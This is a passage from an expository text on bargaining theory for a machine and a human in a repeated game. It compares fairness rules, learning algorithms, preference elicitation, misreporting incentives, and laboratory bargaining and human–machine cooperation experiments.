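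The proposal has no complete proof. Its supporters conjecture that two such agents end up either near the frontier or with one of them receiving only its security value. The second outcome is possible because every agent keeps a hypothesis under which the partner might do anything, and an agent that falls back on that hypothesis only protects itself. The method also assumes that an agent can recover from testing a wrong hypothesis, which is false if the partner responds to one mistake by never cooperating again.

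*No-regret learning* has firmer results in a simpler setting. An algorithm has no regret if its long-run average payoff is at least as high as that of the best single action in hindsight. *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games* (Kamp, Liebman and Fish, 2025) studies two such algorithms playing the ultimatum game repeatedly. A firm offers a worker a share of a surplus of 1, and the worker sets the lowest share it will accept. If the offer is below that share, both get nothing.

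The algorithms' strategies provably settle close to a Nash equilibrium. But every division of the surplus is an equilibrium of this game, and this result does not determine which one they reach. In simulations with different starting strategies, the algorithms reached many different divisions, often unequal ones.

The proof shows how the outcome depends on the starting strategies. Suppose offers come in steps of 0.1 and the highest share that the worker ever insists on is 0.5. An offer of 0.5 gives the firm 0.5 for certain. An offer of 0.4 gives it 0.6, but only if the worker accepts, so the lower offer is worse for the firm if the worker insists on 0.5 more than one time in six. If the worker insists on 0.5 less often than that, the firm learns to offer less, and the worker in turn learns to accept less. The highest share that the worker insists on can fall during learning but never rises.

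Kamp and colleagues also simulated a version in which the worker can reject the firm's offer and make a counteroffer. The algorithms again reached approximate equilibria and learned to use threats, including some that would not have been in their interest to carry out.

This setting resembles a repeated partnership more than a single negotiation does, since the players meet many times and sign no contract. However, each algorithm sees what every alternative action would have earned, which a person in an ordinary partnership would not. The theorem also covers only the ultimatum game, in which the same side always makes the offer. A machine that proposes every schedule has the firm's role in that game, so a person who accepts a few low offers early could teach it to keep making them.

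## Proposing a target when the partner's utilities are unknown

So far we have taken the person's payoffs of 0, 11 and 20 as given. A machine with a new partner knows only its own payoffs at first. It has to infer the person's payoffs from what they say and do, and it can go wrong in three ways.

It may not know the *unit* of the person's payoffs, which their choices alone cannot reveal.

The proposer may not know the *curvature* of its partner's utility, which is how quickly extra points lose value. If 11 and 20 are points, such as minutes saved, the partner may value 20 points much less than twice as much as 11. Such a partner is risk averse and prefers 11 points for certain to a gamble that averages 11. They may also dislike an uneven stream of good and bad rounds, which matters because most targets mix projects.

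The machine may also not know what the person cares about beyond the listed payoffs. Suppose the person minds being behind, and loses a quarter of a unit of payoff for each unit by which the machine's average exceeds theirs. B is then worth 7 to them instead of 11, and the Nash target moves from (27, 11) to (18.75, 13.75) in the listed payoffs, so a machine that knew the listed payoffs but not this preference would propose the wrong schedule.

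### What each solution needs to know

| Solution | Common unit | Each side's fallback | Ideal gains | Shape of the person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Utilitarian | Yes | Only to keep both sides from falling below it | No | Yes |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash | No | Yes | No | Yes, but only near the target |

In the project game, the Nash rule needs the least information about the person's utilities. Let p be the value of B to the person as a fraction of the value of C, with refusal at 0. The lottery procedure described earlier measures p, and the listed payoffs give 0.55. If the pair chooses B in a share s of the rounds and C in the rest, the machine gets 27s and the person gets 1 − (1 − p)s of C's value. The product is largest at s = 1/(2(1 − p)), which is 1 or more whenever p is at least one half, so for any such p the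 pair should never mix in C. They should not mix in A either, because B gives the machine more than half the value of its favourite. The Nash target is therefore B in every round.

The machine therefore only has to learn whether p is at least one half. It can ask whether the person would rather work on B every time or take turns between C and A, both schedules the pair could play. Turn-taking gives the person half of C's value on average, so if they choose B, p is at least one half and B is the Nash target.

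The Kalai–Smorodinsky target depends on p. As p rises from 0.5 to 1, the person's share at that target falls from 12.3 to 8.3 points.

The same question also detects the person who minds being behind. B is worth 7 to them and turn-taking 7.5, so they would choose turn-taking. The machine could then infer that the listed payoffs were wrong or incomplete, but not why. One question is enough only because the game has a single compromise project. With dozens of projects, the machine would need many more answers.

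### When the person dislikes risk or uneven rounds

Suppose the person values each round at the square root of the points they get from it, and cares about the average of these values. C is then worth about 4.47 and B about 3.32, so p is 0.74. B now gives the person 74 per cent of their ideal gain and the machine 67.5 per cent. To equalise the two, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule replaces B with A in about one round in sixteen. The person gets about 10.3 points instead of 12, and the machine gets 27.8 instead of 24. The Nash target stays at B because p is above one half.

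The answer changes if the person can save points and spend them later. They then care about their average number of points, and the square root applies to that average.

| How the person values points | Nash target, in points | Kalai–Smorodinsky target, in points |
|---|---|---|
| One for one | (27, 11) | (24, 12) |
| Square root of each round's points | (27, 11) | (27.8, 10.3) |
| Square root of the average | (27, 11) | (28.2, 10.0) |
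| Cube root of the average | (30, 8.5) | (30, 8.4) |

With savings, the Nash target is no longer B once the curvature is a little stronger than a square root. The machine can't learn the curvature by asking about schedules, because a person who ranks schedules by average points ranks them the same way however strong the curvature is. It would have to ask about gambles over the whole partnership, such as a coin flip between C forever and no cooperation at all.

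The losses in the table are examples of a general result. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two players divide something without risk, each does better against a more risk-averse partner under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. If two players with linear utilities split 100 points, each gets 50. If one of them instead values points at their square root, that player's share falls to 33.3 under Nash and 38.2 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

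*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that caution weakens a bargainer under the Nash rule only when it concerns risks that involve bad outcomes, although economists often quote this theorem as if any kind of caution did. A person who values every point up to 50 equally and has no use for more is risk averse about good outcomes, yet still gets 50 of the 100 points under the Nash rule. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky the same person gets 33.3, because 50 points already give them their ideal gain.

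Rausser and Simon also prove that for any bargainer there is another who is more risk averse about every gamble that excludes breakdown and comparably bad outcomes, yet does better against every opponent. A machine that measured a person's risk aversion with everyday gambles could therefore be wrong even about whether that aversion helps or hurts them in bargaining. The gambles that matter most include the possibility that the partnership fails, which people have rarely had to weigh.

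The effect reverses when the agreement itself is risky. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that might leave a player worse off than disagreement would. The more risk averse that player is, the better the terms they need to agree.

A repeated game can have the same structure. Suppose B is unavailable and the person could earn 5 points a round working alone, which is more than they get from A. If their utility is linear in points, both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions assign C to five of every eight rounds, and the person averages 12.5 points a round. If they instead value each round at the square root of its points, both solutions assign C to three of every four rounds, and the average rises to 15.

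The theorem describes what bargaining would produce, which a designer need not accept as fair. Someone with no savings has good reason to fear a breakdown, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can give them less because of that fear. The designer could apply either rule to points rather than utilities, which would give the person with square-root utility 12 points under Kalai–Smorodinsky instead of 10.3. The target would then not depend on how the person values points, which could be an advantage or a drawback.

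### Learning the egalitarian target from noisy payoffs

If both sides can see every payoff, an algorithm can learn the target by playing. Tossou and colleagues built one called UCRG (Upper Confidence for Repeated Games). Each joint action pays each player a random amount between 0 and 1, and neither player knows the averages at first. Two copies play each other and aim for the egalitarian target, using leximin to break ties.

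UCRG keeps a set of *plausible games*, meaning all payoff tables that fit what the players have seen. After N plays of a joint action, its true average payoff lies within √(ln(1/δ)/(1.99N)) of the observed average, except with a small probability governed by δ. If we divide the project game's payoffs by 40 to fit the scale and set δ to 0.01, the margin for each side's payoff from B is about 6 of the original units after 100 rounds of B and about 0.6 after 10,000.

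The algorithm is *optimistic* in that it plans as if each payoff were the highest in the plausible set. The players then try joint actions that it overrates, and the new observations correct the estimates. The algorithm estimates security values pessimistically, because a player that overrates its own would ask for too much. It finds the strategy that looks safest under the high payoffs, then calculates what that strategy would earn against the worst reply under the lowest plausible payoffs.

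Each copy then computes the egalitarian mixture with the weight formula given earlier. Both play this mixture for an *epoch*, which ends when the number of times they have played some joint action doubles. They interrupt the mixture to play any joint action whose uncertain payoff could distort a security value or the target.

Tossou and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total by which a player's payoffs fall short of what the egalitarian target would have given from the first round. They prove that after T rounds both players' regret is, with high probability, at most of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the number of rounds grows eightfold.

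That is slow. For four joint actions, 100,000 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the full bound is about 47,000, which still allows a shortfall of almost half a unit per round. In simulations of that length, the algorithm outperformed a simple method that explores first and then commits to a mixture.

Tossou and colleagues also prove that any algorithm must have regret of at least order T^(2/3) in some game, so no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate. Single-player learning problems of this type typically allow regret of order √T. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The difference comes from the jump in the leximin target. In their worst case, the first player gets 1/2 from every joint action, while the second player gets 1 from one joint action and 1/2 from all the others. The leximin target is then (1/2, 1), because the first player's payoff is always the same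 and the tie-break favours the second player.

Now suppose that one other joint action gives both players 1/2 + ε, where ε is tiny. The first player can now gain something, so the target moves to (1/2 + ε, 1/2 + ε), and the second player loses almost half a unit per round. To find out which game they are in, the players must try each joint action about 1/ε² times. With ε at 0.01, that means about 10,000 plays, and if the extra ε is absent, the second player loses about half a unit in each. If the players skip the test and the extra ε is present, the first player loses 0.01 per round, or 10,000 over a million rounds.

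UCRG deals with this by treating near-ties as ties. If a joint action leaves one player within a small tolerance of its egalitarian payoff and gives the other more, the pair plays that action. The tolerance shrinks over the rounds. This is also a reasonable response to the earlier objection that leximin would take 7 units from one player to give the other 0.1.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky targets would also jump in this worst case, though by less. With ε present, under both rules the players would split their rounds about equally between the two special joint actions, and the second player would get about 0.75 instead of 1.

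The greater obstacle for a machine with a human partner is that both players must see both payoffs after every round. The machine cannot observe the person's payoff, which is a feeling or a benefit, so the person would have to report it thousands of times, on a scale comparable with the machine's, while also following the algorithm.

### Methods that need less information

Some earlier learning agents see only their own payoffs, but they assume payoffs without noise and have no guarantee for a limited number of rounds, as Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, an earlier version of the UCRG work. The no-regret algorithms that Kamp and colleagues simulated do not need the partner's payoffs either, but their starting strategies determined the split.

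Players can also negotiate before they play. In Parras and Zazo (2020), *A Distributed Algorithm to Obtain Repeated Games Equilibria With Discounting*, each player knows only its own payoffs. Under the paper's method, Communicate & Agree, each player first looks for joint strategies that it would have no reason to abandon, because any departure leads to permanent punishment. It sends these to the other players, who check them against their own payoffs, and the players list the strategies they all accept. They then draw strategies from the list at random, discarding those that are worse for everyone than the one drawn, until a single efficient strategy remains.

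A person could take part by answering yes or no to proposed schedules, without ever stating a number. By the folk theorem, the result would be stable as long as both sides can see each other's actions. But the outcome depends on which strategies the players happened to propose and draw, so the method finds an efficient outcome without choosing between (15, 15) and (27, 11). It also rewards a person who says no to everything except C.

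Gupta and colleagues tried to get a definite compromise from answers that are nearly as simple. A mediator proposes a small change to the current plan, and each party says which plan it prefers or that it is indifferent. With enough answers, the mediator can estimate the direction each party would most like to move in, but not how strongly it wants to move.

No method can find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every bargaining problem from the parties' preferred directions alone. Squaring one party's costs leaves its preferred directions the same, so a fixed method that uses only those directions must return the same plan before and after. But squaring can move both solutions, as shown earlier, so the method must be wrong in at least one of the two problems.

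This is less of a problem in a repeated game than it sounds. If the person cares about the average value of their rounds, their preferred direction among schedules shows how they value B relative to C and refusal, which is the p that both rules need. The theorem does apply to the person who saves points and has a curved utility for the average. They answer questions about schedules as someone without that curvature would, but their Nash target may be (30, 8.5) instead of (27, 11).

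Gupta and colleagues propose a different target, the *direction-based bargaining solution* (DiBS). The mediator first finds each party's favourite plan. At every step, it moves the current plan in each party's preferred direction, by an amount proportional to the plan's distance from that party's favourite. The process settles where these moves cancel out. Without the distance weighting, the moves for two parties who want opposite things would cancel everywhere, and the plan would stay wherever it began.

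When the parties disagree about a single number, DiBS proposes the point halfway between their favourites, however strongly either side feels. The compromise also depends on how the mediator describes the plans. If one traveller wants to drive at 50 kilometres per hour and the other at 100, the halfway point is 75. If the mediator asks about the time per 100 kilometres instead, the favourites are two hours and one hour, and the halfway point is an hour and a half, or about 67 kilometres per hour. DiBS avoids comparing utilities by comparing distances between plans, so someone has to choose how to measure distance.

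The number of questions is also a practical problem. In one experiment, ten simulated investors shared a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks, and the mediator asked each of them between 1 and 10,000 questions per step. More questions gave more accurate results, and larger portfolios needed more questions. Even with very few questions, the median result was closer to the DiBS target than the starting portfolio was. Software can answer 10,000 questions per step, but a person could manage only the low end of the range.

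### Inferring preferences from choices and words

A machine can learn faster if it begins with a few hypotheses about the person. Suppose it thinks the listed payoffs and the square-root version are equally likely, so p is either 0.55 or 0.74. It offers a choice between B in every round and a cycle of C, C and A, which is worth two thirds as much as C. The person should choose the cycle if p is 0.55 and B if p is 0.74. If people choose the option they prefer four times out of five, one choice of B raises the probability of the square-root version from 50 to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to 94 per cent.

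The method depends on its hypotheses including the real reason for a person's choice. For example, if the person chooses B because they find switching tiresome, the machine will classify them as risk averse and, under Kalai–Smorodinsky, offer them less.

Language models let a machine also use what the person says. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), a language model turns each remark into a signal with a target (an issue, an option or a comparison between two of them) and a stance (such as preferring or opposing it). The agent converts these signals into probabilities over the speaker's possible preferences and combines them with evidence from observed deals. The current version assumes that speakers are broadly truthful. A suggested extension would trust remarks less when they conflict with the speaker's offers.

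A person's remarks can hint at how much they care compared with others, which their choices cannot do. *MIND* (2026), a system in which language-model agents plan a trip together, instructs each agent to rate the proposer's priority from 1 to 10 based on the wording, with "must" at 9 or 10 and "prefer" between 1 and 4. The agent should then yield if the proposer's priority seems higher than its own, look for a middle ground if the two are similar, and push only if its own is much higher.

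Weighing people's preferences by how strongly they word them comes close to the utilitarian rule, because it treats strength of wording as a common unit. This would be a poor unit for a machine that works with people, since some people say "must" about lunch while others say "I'd slightly prefer" about their health. Anyone who worked out the rule would also have a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

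Knowing a partner's preferences does not guarantee a good proposal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, warranty and delivery date. In some runs, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The informed models identified them early and accurately in their reasoning. Yet when only the seller had the information, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse.

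The models often moved their offers towards what the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return. When both sides had the summary, the sum of their payoffs rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, on a scale where each side's ideal outcome counts as 1. The final agreements followed the first price mentioned much more closely than the two sides' priorities. Requiring each model to state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted back did not make the agreements more efficient.

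Cosentino and colleagues treat the seller's generosity as a strategic failure, but concessions may be appropriate for a machine that aims for a fair target. The dependence on the opening price is a problem under any of the four rules, because that price isn't an input to any of them. The setting may exaggerate how readily the models concede, since walking away was worth no more to them than the worst possible contract. The models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better. Still, the experiment is a reason to use a language model only to estimate the person's preferences, and to compute the target from those estimates with ordinary arithmetic.

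### Why the person might not answer truthfully

A person who knows how the machine chooses its target can gain by misdescribing their payoffs. The table shows the true average payoff the person could get in the project game if the machine believed everything they said. In the middle column, they answer truthfully except for the unit. In the last column, they misstate only the value of B.

| Rule | Truthful answers | False unit | False value for B |
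|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 20 | 11 |
| Egalitarian | 15 | almost 20 | up to 15.6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12 | 12 | up to 13.3 |
| Nash | 11 | 11 | up to 13.3 |

A person can gain by exaggerating their payoff unit under the utilitarian rule and by understating it under the egalitarian rule. Neither lie works against the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, because they ignore payoff units. This is a practical argument for ignoring units even if people's utilities are comparable, since a machine could rarely check a claim about the unit.

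Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the person gains by understating how much B is worth to them. If they say that B is worth 7 instead of 11, the Nash rule gives them C in three rounds out of thirteen, and they average 13.1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 13.2. If they report less than 6.5, the machine calculates that alternating between A and C is better than using B, and the person gets only 10. The machine's owner could also understate what B is worth to the machine, but this would raise the machine's payoff to at most 28.2.

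A person who makes B sound worse is pretending to be less risk averse than they are. A theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler explains why this helps them. When two risk-averse players divide a fixed number of points, each does best by claiming to be as tolerant of risk as the other will believe. If neither can credibly claim to like risk, both claim linear utility and they split the points equally, so the more risk-averse player gets more than if both had told the truth.

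An agent can also exaggerate by squaring its costs. Gupta and colleagues simulated ten agents choosing positions on a plane and squared the costs of five of them. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted strongly in favour of those five, while DiBS still gave a balanced result. But an agent can manipulate DiBS by misstating its preferred outcome. If one traveller wants to drive at 100 and the other at 70, the compromise is 85, but the second can lower it to 75 by claiming to want 50.

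For a machine that uses the Nash rule, lies about the fallback are more dangerous than any of these. If the person falsely claims to have other work worth 10 a round, their payoff rises from 11 to 15, which is more than they could get by giving any false value for B. Only the utilitarian rule without a floor is unaffected by lies about the fallback.

Repeated play gives the machine some chance to check these claims. Someone who says B is worth 7 to them should prefer alternating between A and C, which gives them an average of 10. The machine can offer that choice and see what they do. If B is really worth 11 to them, keeping up the lie loses them 1 point per round during the test. Afterwards they gain about 2 points per round under the Nash rule, so they can easily make up the loss from a short test. The machine can test a claim about outside work by letting the person leave, but it earns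 nothing while they are away.

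## Which solutions people reach when they bargain and play

A person who describes their payoffs honestly may still reject a target they find unfair. Researchers have studied what people accept by paying them to bargain in laboratories. These experiments help choose among the four rules only where the rules give different answers, and many of the experiments use problems in which the rules agree.

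### Splitting a dollar and splitting chips

An experimenter has to know the players' payoffs to compare their agreements with a rule's target. *Two-Person Bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) assumed that each player's utility was the money they received. Sixty male undergraduates sat in pairs at a table and talked freely about how to share a sum of money. Pairs that failed to agree got none of it.

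Ten pairs divided a dollar without restrictions, and all of them split it equally, an outcome consistent with every rule. In another ten pairs, one player could receive at most 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then gives the other player 62.5 cents, because that player's maximum possible gain is larger, but all ten pairs again split the dollar equally.

The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both assign 30 chips to each player, so they earn 60 cents and 30 cents. The utilitarian rule gives every chip to the player who earns 2 cents per chip. All ten pairs gave that player 20 chips and the other 40, so each earned 40 cents.

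Only the egalitarian rule fits all three results. Nydegger and Owen had predicted an equal division of the chips, and they attributed the actual outcome to a norm of fairness that strangers fall back on in unfamiliar situations. The result with the cap, which they took as support for Nash's independence axiom, is weak evidence for it, because people who want equal shares would ignore the cap whether or not they accept independence in general.

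### Bargaining over chances

Experiments that treat money as utility did not persuade game theorists, according to Stanford's *Nash Bargaining* lecture slides. Nash's theory represents every difference between people in their utilities, so an experiment that assumes everyone has the same utility for money cannot test it properly.

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe how they avoided this problem in an experiment they published in 1979. Two players divided 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning a personal prize. For a player who cares only about their own prize, 40 tickets have exactly 40 per cent of the utility of the prize, however much the player dislikes risk. The experimenter therefore knows each player's utility, on a scale from 0 for no prize to 1 for the prize, without measuring it.

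On this scale, tripling one player's prize only rescales that player's payoffs, so the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still assign 50 tickets to each player.

The players typed messages to anonymous partners. In one game, one player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prize, and they divided the tickets almost equally, with an average gap of 2.5 tickets. In eleven pairs, both players knew both prizes, and the player with the smaller prize received about 35 more tickets than the other, a split of roughly 67 to 33. A split of 75 to 25 would have equalised their expected winnings, so the average agreement lay between equal chances and equal expected winnings, and closer to equal expected winnings.

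This could mean that people do not bargain as the invariance axiom requires. It could also mean that they care about how much their partner wins, so a player's utility depends on more than the number of tickets they hold. In that case, the axiom might still hold for their true utilities, as it would for the person described earlier who minds being behind the machine. Under either interpretation, a person who can see how much the machine gains may find a target calculated from the two sides' separate payoffs unfair and reject the machine's proposal.

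### People equalise what both sides can see

Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment used chips with a cash value instead of tickets. Players had a new anonymous partner for each game and 12 minutes to agree. They reached agreement in 177 of 184 games, and 164 of those agreements were efficient.

In some games, one player's chips were worth 1 cent each and the other's 3 cents. Players who knew only the value of their own chips divided the chips about equally. When players knew both values, the average agreement lay between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money, as did 37 of the 41 efficient agreements.

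In another set of games, one player had to give up two chips for each chip the other gained, and they could receive at most 150 and 75 chips respectively. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which don't depend on payoff units, both give these players 75 and 37.5 chips. Pairs who knew only their own chip values mostly settled near 50 each. Invariance to rescaling therefore failed even when players couldn't compare money, because they compared chips instead.

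Roth and Malouf also tested what happens when exactly equal gains would waste tickets. In one lottery game, one player could have up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and neither player's tickets reduced the other's. All four rules select (60, 30), provided the egalitarian rule uses the leximin tie-break. Exactly equal gains would be (30, 30). Seventeen of 19 pairs agreed on (60, 30) and only one on (30, 30). In a second game, the players shared up to 90 tickets and one of them could have at most 40.

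| Test | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Utilitarian | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar, first player capped at 60 cents | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (37.5, 62.5) | Any full split | (50, 50) in all 10 pairs |
| Chips worth 2 cents and 1 cent, payoffs in cents | (40, 40) | (60, 30) | (60, 30) | (120, 0) | (40, 40) in all 10 pairs |
| Two of one player's chips for one of the other's | (50, 50) | (75, 37.5) | (75, 37.5) | (150, 0) | Near (50, 50) on average |
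| 90 tickets, second player capped at 40 | (50, 40) | (50, 40) | (62.3, 27.7) | Any full split | (50, 40) in 10 of 19 games; 4 ended without agreement |

In every row, the most common agreements match the egalitarian target in the units that both players could see. The Kalai–Smorodinsky target fits poorly throughout. People do not seem to treat a partner's higher maximum payoff as a reason to give that partner more.

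But people do not equalise every number they are shown. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reviews a 1981 lottery experiment in which the experimenters stated the prizes in chips. Players who knew how many chips their partner could win, but not what those chips were worth, divided the tickets equally, as they did without this information. Once they also knew the cash values, the agreements moved towards equal money.

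Most people will not see a machine's payoff table, and a number such as 27 would mean little to them if they did. They can see how often the pair works on each project, so they might think it fair to work on each side's favourite equally often. In the project game that gives (20, 10), which is worse for both than B. This is a guess from experiments with chips and tickets, but it suggests that a machine proposing B should explain why taking turns would leave both worse off.

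### Who knows the stakes

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, asked which player's knowledge causes the shift towards equal money. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. Each player always knew their own prize, and the experimenters varied which players also knew the other's prize. They also varied whether it was common knowledge who knew what, meaning that each player knew what the other knew, and knew that the other knew this too.

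The split of tickets depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes, which makes sense because only that player can use the difference to argue for more tickets. Stanford's slides give the share of games that ended without agreement.

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
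| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Talks failed most often when the $5 player knew both prizes and the $20 player did not know this. That is probably because the $5 player asked for more than half of the tickets, and the $20 player saw no good reason for the demand. A person with little to gain from a partnership could seem just as stubborn to a machine that does not know this. The machine would do better to ask why the person is refusing than to treat the refusal as a tactic.

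In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, Huang and colleagues reach the related conclusion that buyers' and sellers' concern for fairness affects their deals less when they have less information. A machine that reveals nothing about its own gains might therefore get better terms. Those terms would be no fairer, and the person might resent them if they learned the facts later.

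### Equality against a larger total

When players divide a dollar, every full split has the same total, so equal shares don't reduce it. In the project game, equal gains lower the total from 38 at B to 30. According to *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining*, experiments have consistently found that people are drawn to equal money earnings, but have rarely tested whether this holds when equality reduces the total.

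Fabio Galeotti, Maria Montero and Anders Poulsen tested it in a 2019 paper. Pairs avoided an equal outcome if another was better for both. Even when the equal outcome was efficient, many chose an unequal one with a larger total, more often when the better-off player gained more from it. This is evidence against a strict egalitarian target in a game like the project game, and shows that the preference for equality in the chip experiments has limits.

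The same paper found a compromise effect that violates independence. Adding an option can make a middle option more popular even if nobody chooses the new one. Nydegger and Owen had described how this could happen with two friends who must order the same dish to get a discount. One prefers steak to roast beef and roast beef to shrimp, and the other has the opposite preferences. If the restaurant offers only steak and roast beef, they might choose steak. If shrimp is also available, roast beef becomes the obvious compromise.

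People also value a compromise for its own sake. When experiments offer pairs two options that each favour a different player, and a middle option that the Nash axioms rule out, the pairs still agree on the middle option fairly often. If B gave only (18, 9) in the project game, alternating between A and C would be better for both players, but some people might still prefer to work on B every time. A few even insist on equal division when it leaves one player with less than they would get from disagreement.

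What people consider fair also depends on what the payoffs represent. Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel showed this in 1984 with questions about dividing 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados between two people, Jones and Smith. Jones's body extracts 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's extracts 50 milligrams from each fruit. About four in five respondents gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith the rest, so that both received 800 milligrams.

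If the disagreement point is getting no fruit, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both select this division. Hardly anyone chose the division selected by the Nash and utilitarian rules, which gives Jones all the grapefruit (1,200 milligrams) and Smith all the avocados (600 milligrams).

In another version, the numbers described how much Jones and Smith enjoyed the fruit, measured by what they would pay for it. The proportions were the same, but fewer than three in ten respondents chose to equalise the benefits. About a third gave Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados. People seemed to care more about equality when the choice was about health than when it was about taste.

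The payoff numbers are the same for both sets of answers, so no rule that uses only those numbers can match both. The respondents were judging other people's shares and had nothing to gain, so their answers are better evidence about fairness than about what bargainers accept. A machine needs both kinds of evidence, because the person it works with will judge its proposal and also has a stake in it.

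### What a single meeting leaves out

The players in Roth and Malouf's experiments met each partner once, under a deadline, and the experimenters enforced their agreements. In a repeated game, partners have to enforce their agreements themselves, and they come to expect what happened in earlier rounds.

Roth and Schoumaker studied these expectations. Each person played 25 lottery games with the same prize throughout, either $40 or $10. In the first 15 games, they believed they were bargaining with other people but were actually playing against computer programs. For one group, the programs steered agreements towards 20 tickets for the $40 player and 80 for the $10 player, which gives both an expected $8. For another group, the programs steered agreements towards 50 tickets each.

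In the last ten games, the players bargained within their own group and could see each opponent's recent results. The two groups obtained different payoffs in the same game. Each player expected the usual division and expected the opponent to insist on it, so neither had a good reason to ask for more.

*Focal points and bargaining* (1993) describes a similar experiment, which conditioned players to use four bargaining solutions in a simple game of simultaneous demands. Both designs treat a solution as a habit that partners can learn from each other.

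These results make it harder to test a machine's target on its users. Someone who has worked for a month with a machine that follows the Nash rule may accept (27, 11) because they are used to it. Their acceptance shows that the target is stable, but the egalitarian target might have been just as stable if the machine had started there. The machine's first proposals therefore matter more than a one-off experiment would suggest, and a designer cannot use later acceptance to justify them.

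### S# and the value of talk

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) studied repeated play between people and machines in *Cooperating with Machines*. They began with S++, an expert algorithm that chooses among ready-made strategies as it plays.

Like Stimpson and Goodrich's agents, S++ has an aspiration level that moves towards the payoffs it receives. It chooses only among strategies that could yield at least that much, and follows one for several rounds before adjusting the level. In the project game, an aspiration of 30 would rule out naming B every time, which gives the machine 27. If the person refused for long enough, the aspiration would fall below 27 and B would become acceptable.

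Crandall and colleagues compared S++ with 24 other algorithms across 144 types of two-player, two-action games. It was the only one near the top on all six measures in both short and long games. It did not cooperate consistently with people, but it cooperated with them about as often as they cooperated with each other.

They then added *cheap talk*, which is non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. The new version, S#, can propose a plan, threaten, praise or explain itself, using a fixed list of phrases. It also prefers strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.

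Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, 66 participants played Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine. Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, whether two people played each other or a person played S#. Many participants could not tell S# from a person, though S# made more threats and people gave more praise.

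Pairs of S# agents did much better than pairs of people because many people broke off established cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke their promises. If people struggle to keep even simple agreements, a machine should be wary of targets that require a nine-round cycle. The finding about talk applies to any target, since the machine can propose (15, 15) in words as easily as (27, 11).

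These experiments provide little evidence about which target is fair. The standard forms of chicken and the prisoner's dilemma are symmetric games, in which the same point satisfies all four rules. Crandall and colleagues also define mutual cooperation as the Nash solution, so their measure could not favour another rule.

S# has no fixed target either. Its predecessor S++ starts by trying to exploit its partner and turns to fair strategies when that fails. Against an algorithm that gives in, S++ learns to keep taking the larger share. A person who gives in easily might therefore end up with the smaller share, even though the pair appears to cooperate well.

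### Taking turns in the block game

The same paper tested a game in which two players share nine blocks. They take turns choosing until each has three, and each scores points if their blocks form a valid set. An obvious fair outcome gives both players 18 points. They do better by alternating who takes the most valuable set. That player scores 40 and the other 10, so each averages 25 over two rounds.

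Crandall and colleagues identify this alternation as the Nash solution, but because the game is symmetric, it satisfies the other three rules too. It gives a total of 50 points per round, compared with 36 for the simple split. An outcome in which one player always gets 40 and the other always gets 10 would also satisfy the utilitarian rule.

The human results come from S#-, an early version that sent messages but did not respond to them. Like people, it earned substantially more with human partners when it could send messages. The game tests whether partners can give up equality in each round for equality on average, which matters for all four rules. A player has to accept 10 points now and trust the other to return the favour.

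### Negotiating machines

Shea and Yu's car-selling agent, FDHC (Fairness-Driven Human-Compatible bargaining), aims for the egalitarian solution. It steers the price towards the point where buyer and seller gain equally, which was $13,000 in their exercise. They had 30 people each buy the car from both FDHC and GPT-4, a general language model given only instructions.

| Measure | FDHC | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
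| Average price | $13,032 | $12,702 |
| Average gap between the two gains | about $300 | about $610 |
| Rating as a negotiator, out of 5 | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| Rating for human-likeness, out of 5 | 3.93 | 3.97 |

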